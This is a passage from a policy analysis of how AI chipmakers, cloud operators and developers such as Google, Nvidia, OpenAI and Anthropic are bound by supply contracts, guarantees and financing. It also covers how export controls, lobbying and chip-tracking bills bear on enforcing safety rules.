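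Google's TPUs are the clearest sign of such a change. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, reported in The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power*, put Google's entire stock of TPUs at 600,000 or more. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the world's total AI computing capacity at around 20 million H100-equivalents. If that total has kept growing about 3.3-fold a year, the world added roughly 8 million to 13 million in the third quarter, depending on when it reached 20 million. TPUs would then account for about 15% to 25% of the new capacity. This is a rough calculation from several uncertain estimates, and one strong quarter may not be repeated.

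### Google as chipmaker, cloud operator and developer

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs and supplies the same chips to companies whose models compete with Gemini. It is also one of the biggest buyers of Nvidia's AI chips, according to Efrati, Perloff and Liu in *Behind Google’s TPU Ground War to Lure Nvidia’s Most Loyal Customers*.

Google began selling its AI chips, called TPUs, to other companies fairly recently. It started with smaller cloud operators such as Fluidstack, and in October 2026 Oracle became the first large cloud operator outside Google to offer TPUs for rent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects a small part of its TPU sales revenue this year and most of it in 2027. SiliconANGLE reports that Google believes it can take up to 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue within a few years, which at Nvidia's July rate would be about $36 billion a year. TechSpot's *Google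 plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) cites an analyst's much higher forecast, which would put Google's output in the same range as Nvidia's. To produce that many chips, Google would have to compete with Nvidia for manufacturing capacity and memory.

A safety rule that relies on a chipmaker's power over its customers does not work inside Google. Google's managers decide how many accelerators Google DeepMind gets, so there is no bargain between two companies for a regulator to influence. If a government required chipmakers to withhold accelerators from unsafe developers, Google would have to judge its own laboratory and withhold accelerators from it. A separate chipmaker can credibly threaten to do this because it can sell the chips to someone else. Google can also sell its TPUs to others, but it would bear the loss if Gemini fell behind.

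Google sometimes puts outside customers ahead of its own researchers, as the waiting list for TPUs shows. Its managers presumably compare what Anthropic pays for the chips with what the chips might contribute to Gemini. That comparison is about profit, and a safety rule would affect it only if breaking the rule cost Google more than obeying it. The law would therefore have to place duties and penalties on Google directly, as a developer.

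The same rule would give Google power over its rivals. In 2025 Google rented TPUs to OpenAI, but not its most powerful ones, according to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information. Google was free to do so, and may have had too few to share. But if the law also required Google to judge its rivals' safety, Google would have the same conflict of interest as a cloud operator that competes with its customers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that competing suppliers could put their own need for compute first and could learn about its business from its orders.

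OpenAI still relies on Broadcom to supply its own chip, and Broadcom could refuse, so OpenAI is not in the same position as Google. Even Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom and depends on TSMC and the memory makers. A government that wanted an outside company to enforce a rule on Google would have to go to one of these suppliers.

### How many chipmakers a rule would have to cover

A rule on chipmakers would probably have to cover three or four companies today to reach 90% of the world's new AI compute, up from two or three in late 2024. Nobody seems to have published such a count, so both figures are inferred from incomplete data on each company's share.

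In late 2024, a rule covering only Nvidia and Google may have been enough to reach about 90% of the supply of AI accelerators. The investment bank Jefferies put AMD's market share at 5%, and Amazon made Trainium2, the chip it used to build Anthropic's large clusters, generally available only that December. A rule would now need to cover Amazon too, because its output has grown. Nvidia, Google and Amazon together probably supply close to 90% of accelerators, and adding AMD would make up any shortfall. Amazon's share is the least certain, because Epoch AI has less confidence in its Trainium estimates than in those for any other chipmaker. Huawei also makes accelerators, but an American rule would be unlikely to bind it.

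The number of chipmakers could rise to six or more by the end of the decade. OpenAI and Meta have together ordered 12 gigawatts of chips from AMD, OpenAI's own chip is arriving, and Anthropic's may follow. The count would then depend heavily on how the law defined a chipmaker. If the duty fell on whoever designed the chip, each new chip project would add a company. If it fell on whoever shipped the chip, Broadcom would be responsible for both Google's TPUs and OpenAI's accelerators, and the list would grow more slowly.

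A rule that left out some of these companies would affect developers unevenly. A condition attached only to Nvidia's sales would tightly constrain xAI, and would constrain OpenAI for at least the next year or two. Anthropic could avoid it for new work as fast as Google and Amazon could supply their own chips, and Google DeepMind would barely be affected. The burden would be heaviest for the developers with the least flexible software, whether or not their models were the most dangerous.

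Better evidence could show how quickly this is changing. If OpenAI trained a frontier model from start to finish on TPUs or its own chips, that would show that a developer that started on CUDA can leave, and the date would show how long it takes. Records of the engineers' time and the speed they achieved would be even more useful, and a regulator could ask for them in confidence. The end of the shortage will test Nvidia's power over prices. If its margin then falls mainly on sales to its largest customers, those customers had real alternatives. If it stays near 75%, CUDA and the quality of Nvidia's chips matter more than recent announcements suggest. To work out how many companies to cover, a government would need each chipmaker's quarterly deliveries to each customer. Nvidia, Google and Amazon already have these figures but do not publish them in full.

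## Who is locked in by the supply contracts and the financing

A developer whose software runs on several companies' chips may still be unable to leave a supplier if it has committed to years of payments. The supplier may also be tied to the developer if it has built data centres for it, bought its shares or guaranteed its debts. Most of the large deals of 2025 and 2026 are attempts to address hold-up, because someone must spend tens of billions of dollars on buildings and chips long before the developer earns anything from them.

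### Nvidia's promises to OpenAI and to cloud operators

In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Investing in stages limits hold-up because neither company ever has much more at risk than the next gigawatt. The investment would also have worked like a discount. *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an August 2026 post by Nvidia, puts the revenue from 4.25 gigawatts of its systems at $150 billion to $200 billion, or about $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. At $10 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia would have returned about 21% to 28% of that price in exchange for shares.

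The letter was not binding, and the companies never turned it into a contract. In early 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy a stake for $30 billion instead, reportedly with no conditions about installing chips. Nvidia therefore pays up front and bears the loss if OpenAI's shares fall, and the stake does not oblige OpenAI to buy anything.

The August 2026 deal ties Nvidia and OpenAI together much more closely. Nvidia (2026) announced that SoftBank-backed SB Energy will build and own a data centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, and that OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. SB Energy has to borrow heavily to build it, but OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders want a company with stronger credit to back the lease. Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts. In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions.

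Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that if OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same price and then, if that fails, for a buyer. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, and OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia. Press reports disagreed about whether Nvidia was backing the rent or the buildings. Nvidia's quarterly report (2026) mentions "defined portions of lease and power payments", and the August post adds a commitment on the buildings' residual value, so the guarantee seems to cover some of both.

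The guarantee takes effect in phases as the buildings open, starting in 2028, and shrinks over the life of each lease. It ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) concludes that the guarantee substitutes for the rating OpenAI lacks.

In return for this help, OpenAI gives up the option of buying from another chipmaker at the site. Nvidia could use that to demand better terms each time OpenAI replaces the chips in Ohio, which Nvidia expects to happen several times over 20 years. OpenAI's protection is that it can buy from others for its other sites. Nvidia puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to Nvidia systems at about 12 gigawatts, compared with the 6 gigawatts that OpenAI has ordered from AMD and the 10 it plans to fill with its own chips.

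Nvidia also supports smaller cloud operators that buy its systems. It promises to rent capacity that they cannot rent to anyone else, and these promises totaled $36 billion in July 2026. An operator can take its capacity back whenever another customer offers more, and Nvidia then receives a share of the revenue if certain conditions are met. Nvidia therefore bears much of the risk of weak demand and gets part of the gain from strong demand.

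### AMD's warrants

In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in steps as it buys chips, from the first gigawatt to the sixth, and as AMD's share price reaches a series of targets. The highest target is $600, which would make the full package worth $96 billion. Meta received a similar warrant in February 2026.

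OpenAI has to spend first, on AMD's chips and on adapting its software to them. The warrant rewards it for this AMD-specific investment. If demand falls and OpenAI stops buying, it forfeits the remaining shares, and AMD has to find other customers for the capacity it has reserved.

The warrant is more useful as a discount than as protection against high prices, because a 10% stake would recover only a tenth of any overpayment. The deal is not exclusive, so OpenAI can also use it as an alternative when negotiating with Nvidia.

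### Anthropic's fixed payments

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show a developer's obligations in more detail than any earlier source. By 10 November 2026 it had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Earlier counts were lower because the October version of the filing left the totals blank. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put the obligations at up to $750 billion.

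Some of this money may never be paid. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the 2 November version either depended on conditions, such as the supplier being able to raise money, or could be terminated. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud operator, no longer applies if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its building.

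The firmest commitments are Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts with three cloud operators, which set a minimum total payment for each. Microsoft's minimum is $44.9 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Google's is $121.3 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays only as the operators deliver the capacity, but must pay even if it leaves that capacity idle. The contracts with Google and Microsoft run until 2033, and Amazon's runs until 2036. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives.

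These terms protect the cloud operators from hold-up once they have built the data centres. But Anthropic's customers have made few such promises. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. If demand falls, Anthropic bears the loss first, and its suppliers lose money only if Anthropic can no longer pay them.

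Anthropic has already promised to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, which would come to $68 billion over a year at that rate. It therefore has to keep growing, or raise money, to meet those payments.

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are far more flexible. It plans to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceX, under terms that run into 2029, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Flexible compute is more expensive, though. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute at a significantly higher price than under its long contracts, and gave this as one of the two main reasons for its $567 million operating loss.

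SpaceX is exposed too. One unnamed customer brought in 34.5% of its revenue that quarter, about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. If so, SpaceX could lose a third of its revenue at three months' notice. Anthropic could lose a large amount of compute just as quickly, and Cape Fear Advisors warns that this could happen before replacement capacity arrives. It notes that Anthropic expects to make nearly all of the payments under its conditional contracts after September 2027. For much of 2027, each company will therefore be able to put pressure on the other by threatening to end their contract.

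Anthropic has many suppliers but depends mainly on a few. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX account for about 82% of the cloud purchases that Kahn counted ($389.9 billion of at least $475 billion).

### Suppliers as shareholders and lenders

Some of these suppliers also finance Anthropic. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and offered up to $20 billion more, though it can defer some of the additional money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon bought $5 billion of shares and offered up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones. Google and Amazon profit from Anthropic's growth both as suppliers and as shareholders.

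Neither Google nor Amazon has much formal control over Anthropic. The agreements limit Google to 14.99% of Anthropic and Amazon to 12%, though each investor can waive its own limit. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares with almost no voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". The suppliers' influence therefore comes mostly from their contracts and from money they have not yet paid out.

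Broadcom lends to Anthropic by accepting notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash rent for leased chips. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes. They carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If Anthropic postponed $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion. Notes issued while Anthropic is in breach carry 13% interest, which would bring the debt to $1.90 billion.

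Outside investors have also lent $34.5 billion to a company that will buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's support for $30 billion of this debt made that portion cheaper to borrow. The other $4.5 billion has no such support, so at least some investors will accept the risk that Anthropic fails.

| Deal | Who pays first | Who loses if demand falls | What ends it | Exclusive? |
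|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's stake in OpenAI | Nvidia | Nvidia, as a shareholder | A sale of the shares | No |
| Ohio guarantee | SB Energy and its lenders | OpenAI, then Nvidia up to $105 billion | The end of each 20-year lease, or a satisfactory credit rating for OpenAI | Yes, at that site, with limited exceptions |
| Nvidia's agreements with smaller cloud operators | The operator, which buys the systems | Nvidia, up to $36 billion | The operator can take back its capacity | Covers Nvidia systems |
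| AMD's warrant for OpenAI | OpenAI | AMD, if OpenAI stops buying | Missed purchases or share price targets | No |
| Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | The cloud operators, which build the capacity | Anthropic, as long as it can pay | A serious breach by the supplier | No |
| Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX | SpaceX | Anthropic at first, then SpaceX if Anthropic leaves | 90 days' notice from either side, after an initial period in early 2027 | No |
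| Anthropic's lease of TPUs from the investors' company | Outside investors | Anthropic, then Broadcom for most of the debt | The end of the five-year lease | No |

### Shared risk or circular financing

Suppliers in other heavy industries share risk in similar ways. Gas companies rarely build an export terminal until buyers have signed take-or-pay contracts for much of its output, and aircraft makers sometimes guarantee the resale value of their planes. Nvidia defends the Ohio deal on these grounds. It argues that frontier developers' credit ratings lag behind their growth, that the site will outlast several generations of chips, and that another tenant could use it if OpenAI left. In its post, Nvidia also denies that the deal is circular financing, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease.

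Critics reply that Nvidia's money comes back to it as chip sales, which makes demand look stronger than it is. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) describes the danger that one company's problems spread to the other. In July 2026, newspapers reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for the Ohio campus and separately finance $350 billion of chips. The yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default then rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the insured amount, according to an investor quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. Nvidia later settled on the smaller guarantee.

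The critics have a precedent in Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment that had promised its customers about $8 billion in credit by late 2000. One of those customers, Winstar, went bankrupt the next year. American courts later found that Lucent had used its power as a lender to make Winstar buy equipment it did not need, so that Lucent could report higher sales. They ordered Lucent to return about $188 million.

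Nvidia is in a much stronger position than Lucent was. In October 2026 its guarantees were capped at $118 billion, about two quarters of its recent profits, and it had not yet paid anything under them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Colette Kress, the finance chief, expects frontier developers to provide about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2026. She has also been interim chief executive since Jensen Huang resigned in November, according to Wheatley's *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (2026).

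But Nvidia's losses would probably come at the same time. State of AI argues that the Ohio site would be hardest to rent out just after OpenAI had failed, because other developers might be cutting back too. Nvidia would then have to pay on its guarantee while its sales fell and its investments lost value. Gains on shares in other companies made up about a sixth of its pre-tax profit in the first half of its financial year. It has also committed about $390 billion to its suppliers, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

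Whether these contracts look like sensible risk-sharing or circular financing depends on whether final customers eventually pay for the compute. Anthropic's sales to businesses suggest that they will. The best test will be whether lenders keep financing data centres without a supplier's guarantee, as they did for $4.5 billion of Anthropic's TPUs.

### What each side loses by walking away

A guarantee changes the loss from a broken deal mainly when the developer cannot pay. In an example with invented figures, a developer abandons a data centre and the owner can replace only part of the rent, leaving a shortfall of $20 billion. The chipmaker sells the chips planned for the site to another customer, but earns $3 billion less on them.

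| Situation | Developer loses | Owner loses | Chipmaker loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can pay in full, with or without a guarantee | $20 billion | Nothing | $3 billion |
| Developer can pay only $4 billion, no guarantee | $4 billion | $16 billion | $3 billion |
| Developer can pay only $4 billion, chipmaker has guaranteed the rest | $4 billion | Nothing | $19 billion |

When a chipmaker guarantees a developer's lease, a healthy developer is no freer to leave, because it has to repay whatever the chipmaker pays on its behalf. But the guarantee gives a failing developer much more bargaining power. Suppose the developer asks for a $10 billion price cut to stay in business. Without a guarantee, the chipmaker would refuse, because losing the customer would cost it only $3 billion. With one, the chipmaker would lose $19 billion, so it would rather agree to the cut.

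The Ohio deal could therefore favour either company. As long as OpenAI is doing well, the exclusivity gives Nvidia more power over it. If OpenAI came close to failure, Nvidia would have a strong reason to offer it cheaper chips, more time to pay or new investment.

### How the financing could affect a safety rule

A guarantee could also give a chipmaker more reason to oppose a safety rule that threatened the developer's finances. On the same figures, if a rule raised the developer's chance of failure from 5% to 10%, the chipmaker's expected loss would rise by $950 million with a guarantee, about six times the $150 million increase without one. This is an inference from the terms of the deals, not a report of anything Nvidia has done. A guarantor might support a rule that made the developer less likely to fail, for example by preventing an accident that would ruin it.

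Owning shares in AI developers gives chipmakers another reason to resist, as it does cloud operators. During a shortage, Nvidia could make up for slower sales to OpenAI by selling to a customer that is buying faster, but it would still lose money on its OpenAI shares.

On the other hand, financing gives a supplier information and influence that an ordinary seller lacks. A guarantor has reason to follow a developer's finances and building plans closely. If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia could take over the lease. Google and Amazon can withhold money until Anthropic meets their conditions. A government could require investors and guarantors to add a safety condition, much as some banks lend to large construction projects only if the projects meet environmental standards.

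That influence would be weakest where a regulator needed it most. Nvidia's guarantee ends when OpenAI earns a good credit rating, and Google and Amazon lose this source of influence once they have paid out their money. The known conditions on that money reward fast growth because they are based on revenue and capacity. Lucent's treatment of Winstar suggests that a supplier with power over a customer may use it to sell more equipment. A regulator could sensibly collect information from these companies, but it should not expect them to slow their customers down willingly.

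Take-or-pay contracts also make a pause expensive. If a rule made Anthropic leave a tenth of its committed capacity idle for six weeks, the company would still owe about $800 million for that capacity, at the average rate for the coming year. It could reduce the loss by using the chips to serve customers instead of training. If the contracts also fix its prices, Anthropic could bear the whole cost of a new duty until the 2030s.

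A law that lets a regulator order a cloud operator to cut off a developer should therefore state who pays for the unused capacity. Otherwise the developer and the operator might spend years in court over who pays, and both would have a reason to oppose the order.

### What competition authorities and legislators have done

Competition authorities have examined several of the older partnerships and have mostly not intervened. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation, and in March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI. The US Department of Justice, in its case against Google's search monopoly, at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic, but in March 2025 it asked instead for advance notice of future investments.

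Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied the same three partnerships and reported in January 2025 that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' own cloud services. They also found that some investors had rights to revenue, consultation or a degree of control. They warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give investors sensitive information about the developers. In April 2025 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote to Google and Microsoft asking for details of their partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI.

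All of this came before the Ohio guarantee and most of Anthropic's current contracts. Nvidia has since reportedly paused parts of its revenue-sharing programme with cloud operators. The programme raises a competition question because Nvidia takes a share of some operators' revenue while deciding how many scarce chips they and their rivals receive. But the pause does not show that the programme broke the law.

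Merger law is poorly suited to deals like these because it focuses mainly on control. Under British guidance, the authority may examine whether an investor with a 15% shareholding has material influence, and Google may hold no more than 14.99% of Anthropic. A take-or-pay contract or a guarantee can bind two companies for a decade or more without giving either a vote in the other. Competition law can still apply to an exclusive contract that harms rivals, but Nvidia could argue that the Ohio clause covers only one campus and that OpenAI buys other chips elsewhere.

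## Whether suppliers pass a government's demands on to their customers

Competition law does little to loosen the ties between chipmakers and developers, so a regulator has to work with suppliers that own shares in their customers and sometimes guarantee their debts. The suppliers' power over those customers helps the regulator only if the suppliers use it as the law intends. No government is known to have ordered a chipmaker to enforce a safety rule on an AI developer, but the United States has made related demands. It has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, Congress wants exporters to track their chips, and in 2026 the Pentagon tried to isolate Anthropic from companies that do business with the military.

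### Four years of export controls

Since September 2022 the United States has banned exports of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia stopped selling the A100 and H100 there and soon offered the A800 and H800 instead. These computed about as fast as the originals but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept them within the export limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

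In October 2023 the government lowered the limits. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023) lists the A800, the H800 and a gaming card, the RTX 4090, among the chips that now needed a licence. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was even slower. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required licences for the H20, AMD's MI308 "and their equivalents". Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use, and AMD up to about $800 million, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Nvidia's actual charge was $4.5 billion. Three months after imposing the licence requirement, the administration let H20 sales resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

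Nvidia obeyed each of these rules and then built the best chip the rule still allowed. The government took about a year to restrict the first set of replacements and 18 months to restrict the second. A regulator that set technical limits on chips for safety reasons should expect the same response.

The controls have been much less effective at stopping resale. By July 2024 the Wall Street Journal had described an underground network that took Nvidia's chips into China. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese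 developers remotely use advanced chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. This defence depends on what Nvidia thought at the time. Export law often punishes a seller only for what it knew, had reason to know or deliberately avoided knowing. A seller that makes only routine checks may therefore keep a sale that a thorough investigation would have given it reason to refuse. This problem is much smaller under a ban on selling the H100 to China than under a duty to notice suspicious customers.

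### Paying for permission to sell

In August 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling H20 and MI308 chips in China. When Nvidia filed its quarterly report later that month, the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25% fee. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule replaced the presumption against such sales with a case-by-case review, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. Newsday notes that the approval did not cover Nvidia's best chips, Blackwell and the then forthcoming Rubin. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the fee as a tariff.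 The fee's form probably matters, because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports.

At Nvidia's average gross margin of 75%, a chip that sells for $100 costs $25 to make. If the price stays the same, a 25% fee reduces the profit from $75 to $50, so Nvidia still has a strong reason to sell. The government gets $25 for every $100 of chips it approves, so it has a financial reason to approve more. A safety regulator that depended on such fees would have the same conflict of interest.

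Neither the licences nor the fee led to a large, lasting trade. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence by December 2026. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, but this was about 2% of its revenue, compared with 13% in the financial year that ended in January 2025. A strict rule on sales to China would therefore cost Nvidia much less now, although the company would give up the hope of winning those customers back.

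Chatham House criticises the frequent changes in American policy, which make it hard for suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. Frequent reversals may also weaken compliance, because a company that expects a rule to last three months has good reason to lobby and wait before redesigning its products or giving up a market.

### The bills attached to the defence bill

On 3 December 2026, shortly before Huang testified, Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), said this was the first time he had signalled support for them. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so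 the three measures have a good chance of becoming law. But as of 4 December the leaders had not released the final text, and the details could still change.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. Senator Jim Banks secured its place in the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.

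The MATCH Act would restrict which chipmaking machines ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell to China, and would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. The delay gives those governments time to restrict their own companies, so that American toolmakers do not lose sales to foreign competitors. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of having to stop altogether. China will provide about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, so the company has much more to lose there than Nvidia does.

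All three bills would keep technology away from China. None would make a chipmaker check how an American developer trains or tests its models.

### What the companies lobbied for

In 2025 Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it and, with White House support, kept it out of that year's defence bill. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million on the campaign and hired dozens of lobbyists. Since $5 million is about a thousandth of what the company expected to lose on the H20 alone, even a small chance of success would have justified the expense.

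Nvidia continued to resist through most of 2026. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September the two companies urged the administration to remove or weaken the export provisions in the new defence bill. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, also helped direct the Semiconductor Industry Association's nearly $10.5 million campaign to preserve the industry's sales to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push*.

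Then Nvidia changed its public position. On 30 November it said it trusted Congress to decide which chips could go to countries of concern and in what quantities. It also asked Congress to write the Commerce Department's new remote-access rule into law, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). By then Nvidia had few sales left in China, and a law would also restrict AMD. But the announcement came three days before Huang had to testify about smuggling, so political pressure probably mattered at least as much as the lost sales.

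Anthropic has lobbied for stricter controls. In September 2026 it left the Information Technology Industry Council, a large trade association, over the group's position on chips (Curi, 2026, *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*). Anthropic does not sell its models to Chinese-controlled companies, and Chinese developers compete with it, so it loses almost nothing if they get fewer chips. It may gain, because more chips would be left for everyone else. Microsoft and Amazon reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given them priority over Chinese buyers. Anthropic says its concern is national security, but its commercial interest favours the same policy, so one cannot tell from its lobbying which matters more.

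OpenAI used to take a similar position. In March 2025 it told the administration that it supported "strict export controls" on China, but a framework it proposed in June 2026 had only one line on export controls and did not mention China. Congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico that OpenAI had stopped pushing for limits (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). Stan points to Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI and its guarantee for the Ohio data centre. One lobbyist said the reason was that OpenAI did not want to challenge Trump.

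Both explanations are plausible, and the evidence from anonymous sources is not enough to tell which is right. If Nvidia's money did play a part, the supplier's power over a customer weakened support for regulation instead of helping to enforce it.

### The dispute over chip tracking

When members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, they said that the technology to track chips already existed. Nvidia did not publicly confirm this. In August it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The statement also had a commercial purpose, since Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia less than a week earlier to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip.

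As drafted, the bill would accept inspections of data centres, statements from companies, or location signals from chips. It did not require a kill switch. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still opposed it in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

On 12 November 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, gave *MIT Technology Review* a different account. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do what the bill required. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the interview, quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request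 for comment.

Foster wants the bill to pass and was recalling private conversations, but Nvidia's products support his account. In December 2025, three months before the association's objection, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that could indicate which country a chip was in. The association may have been right about some of its smaller members, or about the most demanding version of the signals. But its statement was a poor guide to what Nvidia, its most important member, could do, and Nvidia's general counsel, Teter, had long sat on its board.

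On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud operators outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its location-verification tool. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and cites a CSET estimate that the tool can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is easily enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

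The tool already monitors more than 100,000 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Even if all of them were Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, they would make up only about 2% of the roughly 12 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had supplied by May 2026, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

Nvidia seems able to make smaller customers accept its Fleet Intelligence tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud operators there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a base in Malaysia, told CRN that the new American rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers. But he said his company would adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval for their chips.

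This is the clearest case so far of a chipmaker passing a government's demand on to its customers. Nvidia acted 18 months after the bill was introduced, when Congress was close to making some form of tracking compulsory. It began with smaller operators in Southeast Asia, which was sensible because smuggling is a particular concern among them. But these customers have little bargaining power, so their acceptance is weak evidence of how Microsoft or Amazon would respond to a condition they disliked.

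Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. Nvidia would probably fight this bill much harder, because it comes close to the kill switch the company has publicly rejected.

### How Nvidia rations scarce chips

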